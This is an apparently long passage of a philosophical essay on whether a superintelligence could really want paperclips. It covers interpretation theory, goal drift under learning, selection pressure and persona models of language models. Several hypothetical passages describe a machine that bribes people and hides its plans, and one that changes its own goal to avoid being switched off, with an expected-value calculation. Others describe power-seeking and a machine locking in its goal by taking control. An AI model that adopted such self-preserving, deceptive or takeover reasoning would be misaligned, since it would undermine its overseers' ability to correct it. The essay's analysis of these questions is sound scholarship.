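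The radio man meets Armstrong's condition for having a goal, since he ends up with the radios on from many different starting positions. Smithies and Weiss deny that he has a desire to turn them on. In their view, a desire gives someone a reason to act only because it disposes them to feel attracted to something, and the radio man feels no attraction. If he asked himself why he was turning on radios, he would find nothing in favor of doing so. He could discover his disposition only by watching what he did.

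This view doesn't exclude any goal for being strange. A machine that felt attracted to paperclips could want them, while a machine without feelings would desire neither paperclips nor human happiness. Smithies and Weiss also accept that a creature with no such feelings could have states that motivate it exactly as our desires motivate us. So they would deny that an unfeeling paperclip maximizer has desires, but they give no reason to expect it to behave differently from one that has them.

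### Beliefs and desires as the best interpretation

A more general case for the objection comes from theories of what beliefs and desires are. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker without knowing what the speaker believes or what their words mean. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his view that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs "is all there is to learn".

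Davidson thought interpreters must follow a principle of charity. They should look for an interpretation on which the person is, by the interpreter's own standards, consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". In his view, charity is required because if no interpretation makes a creature broadly sensible, we have no basis for saying that it has beliefs or desires.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. He asked how the physical facts determine what Karl believes and desires, which is different from asking how an investigator could find out. He answered that Karl's beliefs and desires are the ones that best fit the principles people already use to understand one another.

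Two of Lewis's six principles bear most directly on strange goals. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his action should have the highest expected utility of those open to him, as in the steelworks example. The Principle of Charity requires Karl to believe and desire what we think he should, given the life he has led. He may have learned to like raw eel, for instance, but his desires and ours should come from roughly the same basic values.

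Lewis later applied this to Anscombe's example, writing in 1994 that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible" (quoted in Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*). A bedrock craving is a final goal in this literature's terms, so the remark seems to cast doubt on the paperclip maximizer too.

Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is less demanding. We take this stance when we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. If these predictions are reliable across a wide range of its behaviour, Dennett counts it as having beliefs and desires. Chess players take the intentional stance when they expect a computer to protect its queen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses Dennett alongside Davidson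 and Lewis because all three explain attitudes through interpretation. Dennett also relies on what a system "ought" to want, but that can depend partly on its purpose, and somebody could build a machine to make paperclips.

### Karl and the hedgehog

Suppose that every night Karl puts out a saucer of milk for a hedgehog he never sees. Milk in fact makes hedgehogs ill. Two combinations of belief and desire explain his behaviour equally well:

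| | Kind Karl | Cruel Karl |
|---|---|---|
| What he wants | The hedgehog to be healthy | The hedgehog to be ill |
| What he believes | Milk is good for hedgehogs | Milk makes hedgehogs ill |

A crude form of charity doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because kind Karl has the better desire and cruel Karl has the truer belief. Lewis's version also considers how Karl came to his beliefs, and it favours kind Karl if Karl grew up with picture books of hedgehogs drinking milk and nobody told him otherwise. In that case, kind Karl has made a mistake that we would have made in his place, whereas cruel Karl somehow knows something he had no way to find out and wants to hurt an animal for no reason.

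Now suppose a neighbour tells Karl that milk is bad for hedgehogs, and he switches to water. Kind Karl would obviously do this. Cruel Karl would do it only if he held some silly belief, such as that the neighbour was lying and water was even worse for hedgehogs than milk. Karl never sees the hedgehog, so nothing he observes will contradict that belief.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis uses a simplified model to argue that this problem is general. Any sensible interpretation has perverse rivals that predict the same behaviour after the same evidence, because strange beliefs can compensate for strange desires. Behaviour alone can't rule out cruel Karl, so Lewis thinks we need charity to do it.

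But charity creates only a presumption, which evidence can defeat. If Karl responded to the neighbour by putting out twice as much milk, we would have to attribute silly beliefs to him to interpret him as kind. Lewis makes the same point with "quadding", which is like adding except that the answer is 5 whenever any of the numbers is above a certain limit. We should normally interpret someone doing sums as adding, even if they have never dealt with numbers that large. But Lewis allows that a person could decide to tease philosophers by quadding from now on, and would then really intend to quadd.

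### What the paperclip-maker wants

Imagine a machine that has turned half a continent into paperclips. When it ran out of steel, it found new ways to extract iron. When people objected, it bribed some and hid its plans from the rest.

To give the machine an intelligible aim, an interpreter could suppose that it wants people to flourish and believes they need paperclips. This is charitable about its desires but very uncharitable about its beliefs, because to bribe people the machine has to know that they would rather have money than paperclips. The interpreter could add that the machine thinks people don't know what is good for them. But then it should stop when nobody is left to benefit, and a paperclip maximizer would carry on. Its behavior, like Karl's after he doubles the milk, makes the kinder interpretation harder to maintain.

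So charity about beliefs conflicts with charity about desires. The more intelligent the machine is, the less plausible it is that the machine is wrong about something so obvious. Elliott explains that Lewis gave priority to how well an interpretation fits a system's behaviour and its responses to evidence, and used the requirement of sensible aims mainly to break ties. Here the evidence already favours one interpretation, so on Lewis's theory, flexible and far-sighted success at making paperclips would probably be enough for wanting them, despite his remark about mud. Lewis did say that common-sense psychology sets "presumptive limits" on basic desires. He also thought it gave little definite guidance in many unusual cases, so he might have said there was no fact of the matter about whether the machine wants paperclips.

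Davidson gave charity a larger role, but even by his standard the machine is sensible in most respects. It agrees with us about metals, electricity and what frightens people, and it shares many of our instrumental goals, such as having power and materials. It fails to be a lover of the good in only one respect, though everything else it wants depends on that one. Charity is a matter of degree, and it isn't clear that one failure, even a large one, would leave a machine with no desires.

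To predict the machine's next move, we would have to assume that it would do whatever it believed would lead to the most paperclips. We use desires to predict people in the same way, so a follower of Anscombe who still says that the machine wants nothing has to explain what else wanting requires. If the answer is that the machine must see something good about paperclips, we need to know what counts as good.

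### Whose idea of good

Some defenders of the guise of the good say the thesis concerns only the form of action. On their view, anyone who adopts an aim, whatever it is, thereby treats it as worthwhile. This version of the thesis would not exclude the paperclip maximizer, which treats paperclips as worthwhile in every decision. Yao argues that the thesis can't separate intelligible desires from unintelligible ones unless it limits what people can desire.

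Yao accepts that there are limits on what can be wanted, but thinks they depend on what humans find naturally attractive, which includes things we don't think are good. If so, nobody may be able to want mud the way Anscombe's man claims to, but that is because of what humans are like. A machine could have different limits, so the objection no longer has an advantage over the calibration argument. Lenman similarly thinks mud puzzles us because we rely on shared human habits to understand what people want. He allows that some creature might only ever want to go on eating plankton, though he doubts that it would form the concept of a reason. A superintelligent paperclip-maker would need that concept, at least to understand people.

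Lewis also based his principles on humans. He said the common-sense theory behind them defines "belief" and "desire" but also makes an empirical claim about human beings. He knew that charity relied on our own opinion of what people ought to want, and replied that we could hardly use an opinion we didn't hold. That is reasonable when we interpret Karl, whose upbringing and biology resemble ours, but it is much less clear why our opinion should determine what an artificial mind can want.

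If we drop charity entirely, however, Lewis's perverse interpretations return, and we can no longer say that the machine wants paperclips rather than something bizarre that would lead to the same behaviour. We need another way to choose between interpretations, and one of Lewis's own constraints may be enough. He thought we should avoid attributing desires for artificially complicated things, such as a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks. This constraint favours "make paperclips" over "make paperclips until the year 3000 and staples after that". It relies less on human tastes, since it doesn't require us to understand why anything would want paperclips.

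### Applying the theories to AI systems

*AI Wellbeing* argues that several theories of belief and desire, including Davidson's and Dennett's, support attributing both to some existing language agents, which are programs that use a language model to remember events and make plans. In one of its examples, an agent in a simulated town was given the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party in its initial description. Attributing this goal to the agent is consistent with the principle of charity, because people like parties. A better test of Anscombe's objection would be to give the agent a pointless goal in its description and see whether it planned as steadily for that.

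In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) extends Lewis's problem from Karl to machines. Chalmers notes that philosophers have gradually moved away from approaches like Davidson's, which relied on behaviour. Lewis's approach also allows evidence from inside the system. Engineers could look for a part of the paperclip-maker that estimates how many paperclips each plan would produce, then change the estimate and see whether the machine chose a different plan. If it did, they would have a reason to say it wanted paperclips, even if they saw nothing desirable about paperclips themselves.

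Internal evidence alone may not be enough to attribute a goal to a machine. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a common strategy of searching language models for representations that could constitute beliefs, desires and intentions. Its title states the objection to relying on that search alone, which is that interpretability also needs behavior. A count of paperclips stored in memory would not be a desire for paperclips if it never affected what the machine did. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet important conditions for having representations, but find the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive.

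Other philosophers doubt that language models have the right kind of intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, and that it can't plausibly have them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that the words are meaningful but grants that chatbots may lack ordinary desires to express things. Developers train chatbots with reward models, which score individual pieces of text in particular conversations. Nothing guarantees that a reward model will consistently give higher scores to texts that convey any one idea.

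This is a reason to doubt that a chatbot has any definite aim in speaking, whether kind or strange. It wouldn't apply to a paperclip maximizer, which by definition consistently favours one outcome. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about language models to fundamental disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so experiments alone may not settle them.

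### Dangerous without desires

Even if Anscombe's followers are right that nothing can want paperclips for their own sake, a machine could still turn half a continent into paperclips. People who worry about such machines can drop the word "want" and describe a system that reliably selects whatever actions lead to the most paperclips. They would be conceding that the usual description of the paperclip maximizer is wrong, but the machine would be no safer.

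Lewis's own theory allows a gap between what a machine wants and what it does. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he says that what a state represents depends on what it normally does in things of the same kind. When a faulty pocket calculator is in the state that normally means a certain number is in its memory, it has that number in its memory, even if the fault stops the state from having its usual effects. The same could apply if a certain state normally led ten thousand household robots to help people, but a fault in one of them made that state lead to paperclip-making instead. Lewis's theory could imply that the faulty robot wants to help people, even though it may be dangerous to its owner. If nobody had built any other robots like it, the theory would have to rely on what this one does and would do in other circumstances.

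Bostrom leaves room for machines like this in his defence of the orthogonality thesis. He says that an intelligent system might be so alien in its constitution that it has nothing clearly corresponding to human beliefs and desires, and that engineers might still be able to make it pursue any final goal. If so, the thesis could be true whatever Anscombe, Davidson or Lewis showed about desire. But "final goal" would then have to mean roughly what the machine's search for plans is directed towards, rather than something the machine desires in the ordinary sense. That makes the thesis easier to defend, partly because Bostrom is then claiming less about the machine's mind.

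If critics of the thesis said that the machine had no desires, they also could no longer predict that it would give up its goal as pointless, because it would need to have the goal and be able to judge it. If it is only a mechanism that finds ways to make paperclips, it has no desire that it could reconsider.

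## A fixed goal in a growing mind: whether learning changes what an agent wants

A machine that turned half a continent into paperclips would have to learn a great deal along the way, and what it learned might change what it wanted. So someone can accept that a paperclip maximizer could exist and really want paperclips, but still doubt that it would keep wanting them. They may also suspect that keeping this goal would put it at a disadvantage to machines with other goals.

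### Weak and strong orthogonality

Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. The weak form is that some possible agent makes paperclips simply because it wants them. The strong form adds that this agent need not be especially complicated, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself. Arbital accepts that the strong form would be false if a machine had special trouble keeping the goal or designing successors that shared it. Doubting that a strange goal would last therefore means doubting the strong form.

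Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who criticized the thesis in 2024, reads the strong form as a claim about the length of computer programs:

$$K(\text{agent})\approx K(\text{intelligence})+K(\text{goal})+c$$

K is the length of the shortest program, as it was for AIXI's worlds, and c is a constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner takes a million bits and any goal takes another 1,000. Then a paperclip maximizer is no harder to specify than a machine that saves lives. But a goal can take fewer bits if it reuses ideas already in the planner. If the planner has a concept of resources, the goal of gathering resources might take only 50 extra bits. Taylor concludes that some goals suit a given mind better than others, which contradicts the strong form. On these numbers, though, the 950 bits saved are less than a thousandth of the whole program.

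The opposite of orthogonality is that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor calls this the diagonality thesis, after the philosopher Nick Land's talk of a "diagonal" between intelligence and goals. Taylor rejects it too, because theories of ideally rational agents don't specify which utility function an agent has. Taylor's own obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change what an agent wants but doesn't lead every agent to want the same thing. Taylor's rough guess is that the truth is only 3 degrees off the diagonal, though Taylor admits to not knowing what question it is an answer to.

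### Minds that can't calculate everything

The steelworks planner had to compare only two actions. No real machine could calculate the expected utility of every action it might take, so real agents use shortcuts, and their preferences may not fit any utility function.

Suppose a simple machine prefers paperclips to tacks, staples to paperclips, and tacks to staples. If it starts with tacks, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it has its tacks back but has lost three pence. A more intelligent machine would notice this and change its preferences. Taylor infers that consistent values go naturally with high intelligence and inconsistent values with low intelligence, so values and intelligence are not independent.

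This is convincing about muddled preferences, but a paperclip maximizer's preferences are consistent. In the discussion below the Arbital article, a critic brings up circular preferences like these, and a defender replies that all the arguments that depend on the thesis still work if it covers only consistent goals. The critic worries that more restrictions will turn up. If defenders narrow the thesis each time, they will end up claiming only that powerful agents can have whatever goals powerful agents can have. This is a fair warning, but the critic doesn't identify a restriction that would exclude paperclips.

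Taylor models a reasoner with limited computing power using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Programs bet on the statements in a market, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can never be proved or refuted, so two such reasoners may never agree about them, but each reasoner's probabilities for them still shift as it makes its opinions more consistent.

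Taylor thinks values could behave in the same way. If a designer added a symbol for utility to such a system, further thought would keep changing how the system interpreted it, without leading every system to the same interpretation. How much this matters for a goal like making paperclips depends on how much of the goal the designer leaves open to interpretation. A machine that has to work out what is worthwhile has far more to reinterpret than one that has to count paperclips.

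### Turning values into beliefs

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose a machine must choose between acts A and B and considers two possible worlds equally likely. Act A is worth 4 in the first world and 2 in the second, while act B is worth 1 in the first and 6 in the second. A second machine considers the first world twice as likely as the second, but values everything that happens there half as much as the first machine does. Both machines choose act B.

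| | Chance of world 1 | Value there of A and B | Chance of world 2 | Value there of A and B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/2 | 4 and 1 | 1/2 | 2 and 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Second machine | 2/3 | 2 and 0.5 | 1/3 | 2 and 6 | 2 | 2.33 |

Both machines choose B. This works for any number of worlds and any positive weights c(w):

$$\sum_w \frac{c(w)P(w)}{Z}\cdot\frac{U(a,w)}{c(w)}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

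Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Here it is 1.5, so every expected value is divided by 1.5 and the ranking stays the same.

The two machines also keep making the same choices as they get new evidence. If both see evidence that is three times as likely in the first world as in the second, the first machine expects 3.5 from A and 2.25 from B, while the second expects 2 from A and about 1.29 from B. Both therefore switch to A.

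We therefore couldn't use any record of their choices to tell which machine was which. This is a cleaner version of the problem with Karl, whose saucer of milk could be explained by kindness and a false belief or by cruelty and a true one. To say that a machine kept its goal while its beliefs improved, we need to know which part of it is the goal, but its choices fit many ways of dividing it into a goal and beliefs.

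Taylor also argues that intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so it probably affects values too. Taylor considers this weaker than the argument from limited computing power, and there are good reasons to agree. A defender can say that intelligence improves how an agent learns from evidence, while the weights it starts with can vary as freely as its values. Engineers might also find different probabilities stored in the two machines.

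Most importantly, the two descriptions are equivalent only because the machine acts the same way under both. If the numbers in the table count paperclips, the first machine values all paperclips equally. The second cares half as much about paperclips in the first world but thinks that world is twice as likely as the other. Both make the same paperclips. The argument shows that their goal is hard to identify, but it gives no reason to expect them to abandon it.

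Taylor points out that Arbital's story about the rich alien makes the same substitution, replacing a desire for paperclips with a belief that somebody will pay for them. The substitution isn't perfect, since people working for the alien would stop if they found out it had no money.

### Paperclips after a change of physics

An agent's ontology is the set of things in its model of the world, such as tables, atoms or quantum fields. If its goal refers to one of these things and it adopts a better theory that doesn't include that thing, the agent may not know what to pursue. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts a quantum theory that doesn't mention atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

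De Blanc tried out a solution on a very simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc had a computer look for a translation between the two models that would let each predict, as nearly as possible, what the other predicted about the agent's movements and what it would see. The new utility of a square s is the average of the old utilities of the squares s′ that it might correspond to:

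$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

The best translation in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the middle square with the two old middle squares, with a probability of about a half each. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, so the agent still headed for the right-hand end. But a corridor of five squares is very similar to a corridor of four. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

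A goal is harder to translate when the new theory is less like the old one. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a machine that is supposed to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers may not know what matter is ultimately made of, or they may know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the machine's model of the world.

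*Ontology identification*, in its LessWrong version, describes programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei, and who build a diamond-making machine that can only consider theories in which atoms are fundamental. When the machine sees evidence of nuclear physics, it can't do the sensible thing and redefine carbon as atoms whose nuclei have six protons. The simplest explanation open to it is that an enormous computer, itself built from fundamental atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the machine's camera sees. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do in ours. A better design would allow more kinds of theory, but the article gives no formula for carrying the goal from one theory to another.

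A paperclip maximizer would have the same problem. At first it thinks in terms of everyday objects and defines a paperclip as a bent piece of wire that holds sheets of paper together. Then it learns chemistry and has to decide whether a bent row of a thousand iron atoms is a paperclip. A tonne of iron makes a million paperclips of one gram each, but about 10^25 of the tiny ones. A commenter on Arbital wonders what would happen when the machine learned that static electricity can also hold paper together. The diamond-maker has a similar problem with carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The original goal doesn't settle these questions because it was defined in a theory where they could not arise.

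Taylor concludes that intelligence changes goals by changing the concepts that express them. This is a better argument against strong orthogonality than the one based on exchanging beliefs for values, because the two definitions of a paperclip lead to different actions. Taylor also suggests that paperclips are most relevant to minds of roughly human intelligence and are a less natural category for more intelligent ones.

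But a machine may not need to discard the category. People learned about atoms without losing interest in chairs. *Ontology identification* makes the related point that a realistic machine would use several levels of description at once, thinking about wings when it designed an aeroplane and atoms when it did chemistry. If the machine did redefine its goal, it might still fill the world with microscopic paperclips. Human happiness would be at least as hard to redefine, since it has no simple definition in terms of quantum fields, so learning new physics doesn't favour kinder goals.

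A simple mind also can't have goals that don't fit into its crude model of the world. A commenter on *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* thinks that this "kills the orthogonality thesis stone-dead". The limit resembles Bostrom's exception for very unintelligent systems, and it doesn't prevent a clever machine from having a simple goal.

### Values that guide thought

The senses give the clearest example of Heylighen's claim that evolved intelligence has values built into it. A bitter taste makes an animal dislike a berry and also predicts that the berry is poisonous. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly filters out a neutral background. Without such values, an animal couldn't tell what deserved its attention.

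Heylighen uses chess to show how quickly possible actions multiply. A game of 60 turns with about 30 possible moves at each has 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A machine that had to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would face a harder problem. It would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and much else, and then check how its remedies affected one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites increases the risk of rust.

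Yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov without examining all those sequences, and everything it did served the single aim of winning. It used a scoring formula to identify promising positions, which is roughly the role Heylighen gives to values, but the engineers chose the formula because it helped the machine win. Heylighen could answer that nobody has a scoring formula for the whole world, and that rules of thumb for one kind of problem often don't work for another. But the same difficulty would apply equally to a machine whose only goal was to save lives.

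The post *orthogonality is expensive* makes the related point that a mind general enough to serve any goal needs far more resources than a specialized one, because an agent with one purpose needn't learn about parts of its environment that don't affect its reward. This is a reason to expect specialized machines, but it doesn't count against paperclips as a goal, since a machine that specialized in them would save just as many resources.

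Heylighen's account suggests how a goal might drift. A machine that relied on thousands of learned preferences to guide its thinking could come to care about some of them for their own sake, like a person who starts earning money to live comfortably and keeps earning it long after they have enough.

### Whether competition favours intelligence for its own sake

Land thinks this kind of change has a direction. Self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving one's own intelligence begin as means to other ends, but under natural selection they become ends themselves. Intelligence is the most important of these because it improves all the others.

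*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, defends a version of this view. It concedes that strange minds are possible and that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it. It denies only that we should expect a machine that reflects on itself and keeps improving to hold on to a simple goal it picked up by accident in training.

Self-improvement is risky for any goal. In Arbital's example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he can foresee the murders, and a paperclip maximizer will protect its goal in the same way. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it. A machine that rewrites itself may face this choice repeatedly. It could test each change on a copy or improve itself in small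 steps, but that would take time, and less cautious machines might overtake it.

The essayist also thinks that a goal like making paperclips continually holds a machine back, because the machine has to keep translating between its best physics and the human concept of a paperclip, and to resist changes that would make it more adaptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this makes it grow 1% less than an initially equal rival in each round of competition. After 10 rounds it still has 47.5% of their combined resources, but after 500 it has less than 1%. Selection is therefore much more severe when competition goes on for a long time. In Christiano's example of two projects racing to take over the world, a 5% handicap hardly mattered because there was only one race.

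However, an agent that wants something other than intelligence may be at almost no disadvantage while the competition lasts. As Arbital argued about curiosity, a paperclip maximizer would do science whenever that led to more paperclips, and it would acquire power for the same reason. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* explains the view that instrumentally rational agents with most possible final goals have a "default tendency" to seek power. A machine that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only intelligence might therefore behave almost identically for a very long time, and competition can't favour one over the other until they behave differently. The essayist correctly replies that using intelligence as a means doesn't show that a goal would survive reflection and unexpected events, but this doesn't show that wanting intelligence for its own sake would survive them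 any better.

*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares an unstable goal to a pencil balanced on its point. A skilled person can balance one for a while, but eventually a puff of wind knocks it over for good. The comparison leaves out the possibility of continually steadying the pencil. A machine can store many copies of its goal, compare them and repair any that have changed. This would take some effort, but so would protecting any other goal, including the goal of becoming more intelligent.

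The essayist's evidence from humans is also mixed. People evolved drives for food, sex and status, and then built rockets and invented abstract mathematics, which suggests that goals broaden as minds develop. But as the essayist admits, people also still like dinner and flirting. Evolution also gave people various drives that led to reproduction in their old environment, not a conscious final goal of reproducing that they later outgrew. This suggests that a process like training may not produce the goal its designers have in mind, but it is weaker evidence about whether a goal changes once a mind has it.

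In the discussion, one commenter points out that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent, and that small programs that copied themselves quickly and with few resources might outcompete cleverer ones. Thinking uses energy, so selection should favour more intelligence only when its benefits outweigh the energy it uses. A reply is that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Even if that is so, ants show that selection doesn't always favour more intelligence.

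The essayist lists five results that would count against the argument:

- More capable models perfectly preserve their literal training targets when their understanding of the world changes greatly.
- Machines that modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with.
- Agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments.
- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or machines.
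- One machine takes control and locks in a simple goal before competition can remove it.

Researchers could test the third result in simulations. The first result is less useful than it looks, because a machine that fails to preserve its training target may never have adopted that target. Another commenter broadly agreed with the essay but had trouble making its claim concrete enough to bet on.

### Changing a goal to win trust

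Bostrom allowed that a machine might change its goal on purpose so that others would trust it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, a 2020 paper that Häggström co-wrote, describes a hypothetical paperclip maximizer that realizes its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. So it actually changes its goal, giving their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change.

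Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine has a 10% chance of survival if it keeps its goal, and would then make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips. If it changes its goal, it has an 80% chance of survival and would then make 500 tonnes. Its expected output is 100 tonnes if it keeps the goal and 400 if it changes it, so changing the goal is the better choice by the standard of the original goal. This holds only if others can see at least part of the machine's goal and the machine cares how they will treat it.

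A series of such bargains can leave an agent working against its original goal. In another example, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. Then they meet a more powerful machine whose goal is to make thumbtacks and get rid of paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. Agreeing serves their shared goal better than fighting, because the three together can make so many thumbtacks. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept a later change that was worse by its original goal.

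If many equally advanced machines had to compete for barely enough resources to survive, each would have to devote more and more of its goal to influencing the others, or die. The survivors might end up with nearly the same goal, although the paper allows that different goals might work best near a black hole and in space between galaxies. The machines could also agree to limit the competition, if they could stop one another from cheating.

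Unlike Arbital, the paper uses "strong" orthogonality to mean that more or less any pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in every environment. Its examples refute only this claim. The paper holds that "the full Orthogonality Thesis applies" when one machine is by far the most powerful agent around, because that machine has no one to bargain with.

The same reply works against the selection argument. A machine could win early, prevent any rivals from arising and keep its goal. The essayist calls this the real crux and answers that staying in control would still take a lot of thought, because the machine would have to watch for new threats and police its own descendants. But it could do that thinking for the sake of paperclips. Christiano raises a harder problem in the discussion on Arbital. Parts of a large mind might spread at the expense of the rest, and the machine might have to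 work constantly to keep them serving its overall goal. If so, selection could continue inside the machine even if it had no rivals.

### Where a changed goal would lead

None of these critics shows that goal drift would lead to human values. Christiano expects human values to handicap an agent more than a paperclip goal would, and warns that most of the plausible ways orthogonality could fail would be bad news. Taylor expects goals to change with intelligence but not to converge completely. The essayist doubts that a superintelligence would use the stars for paperclips "when they could buy higher capacity for spending stars", but makes no claim about how it would treat people.

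The critics also disagree about how goals would drift, and so about what would replace the paperclip maximizer. The essayist expects the search for power and intelligence to take over. Heylighen thinks a machine with one overriding goal could never manage that search, and that real intelligence needs many competing values.

Someone who expects a superintelligence to stop making paperclips because it would see that they are pointless could therefore be right that it would stop, but wrong about why. It might stop because a rival was growing faster, or because its new theory of physics had no clear equivalent of a paperclip. Neither would give it a reason to start caring about people.

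## Language models trained on human text: how much human intuition carries over

The sand-counter, the paperclip maximizer and AIXI are imaginary, but most AI systems in use today run on language models trained on enormous amounts of text. According to the calibration argument, intuitions about humans are poor evidence about artificial minds because such minds can have a different origin. A language model did not evolve or grow up as humans did, but people wrote nearly everything it learned from, so it may have picked up some of the links between goals and abilities that our intuitions expect.

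### The number of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky draws a map of possible minds. All humans fit in a tiny dot. Around the dot is an ellipse of minds that may be much smarter than us but that we would still recognize as people. Around the ellipse is a region of minds those people might grow into, and the rest of the map contains stranger minds. The map leaves out natural selection because natural selection isn't a mind.

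Yudkowsky calls "What will AIs do?" a trick question, because two AI designs might be less alike than a human and a petunia. He compares having a word for AI to having a word for everything that isn't a duck. He also advises against saying that all minds do something or that none do, since a claim about every mind a trillion bits in size has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false. Arbital makes the same argument with a million bits.

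That advice applies to people on both sides. It counts against "every superintelligence would see that sand-counting is pointless", and equally against "no superintelligence would care about people". But a chance to be false is not a probability. How likely a strange goal is depends on how developers arrive at a mind:

$$P(\text{strange goal})=\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{strange}}P(m\mid\text{training})$$

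Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,024 possible minds and 1,000 of them have strange goals. A mind picked at random would have a strange goal about 98% of the time. If training instead produces one of the other 24 minds 99% of the time, the chance of a strange goal is 1%. Adding a billion strange minds that training never produces would not change that chance.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the counting argument about possible minds to one that creationists use. They count a protein's possible sequences, note that hardly any work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. But evolution modifies what already works. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so getting from one to the other is fairly easy however many useless sequences there are. Developers likewise start from existing systems and human data rather than picking minds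 at random, and an untrained large neural network produces only noise.

The comparison with evolution is less reassuring than Gyges makes it sound, because evolution also produced parasites such as tapeworms. We can know that some minds are easier to reach than others without knowing which ones. Gyges accepts that careless developers could end up with a dangerous mind, and denies only that the number of possible minds makes this almost inevitable.

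Gyges also accuses Yudkowsky and his colleagues of relying on the counting argument, citing their statement that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours. In Gyges's view, that phrase makes sense only if one imagines the preferences being drawn at random. This seems too quick, because an engineer might use the same phrase about an untested rocket landing on its target, given how many things would have to go right.

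A better counting argument is that many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training, just as kindness and cruelty could both explain Karl's saucer of milk. Good behaviour in training therefore doesn't show which goal a model has. How worrying this is depends on which of those goals training tends to produce, which people can study.

### From "possible" to "likely"

Three claims are easy to run together here:

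- An intelligent machine could have a strange goal.
- There is a substantial chance that one will.
- Intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so a machine's goals will almost certainly be strange.

Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support the first claim. The second needs evidence about how developers build machines, and the third needs a great deal of it. Readers who misunderstand the word "orthogonal" can accept the argument for the first claim and end up believing the third. Gyges complains that some people assert the third claim and retreat to the first when challenged.

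If training on human text usually gives models fairly human goals, there is good reason to think that a language model whose only goal is to make paperclips is unlikely, but not that it is impossible.

### Characters from human writing

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the most developed case for applying human intuitions to language models. All three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Developers first train a model to predict how documents continue. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate "personas".

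Developers then train the model further on conversations, rewarding helpful and accurate replies. According to Marks and colleagues, this mainly refines one persona, the Assistant, the character users talk to. They think it makes sense to attribute goals to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel, but that it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network itself. If so, people's experience of humans is relevant evidence, because the Assistant is built from descriptions of humans.

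Some odd behaviour fits this account. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and seemed to reason worse when it did. Developers had no obvious reason to reward either behaviour.

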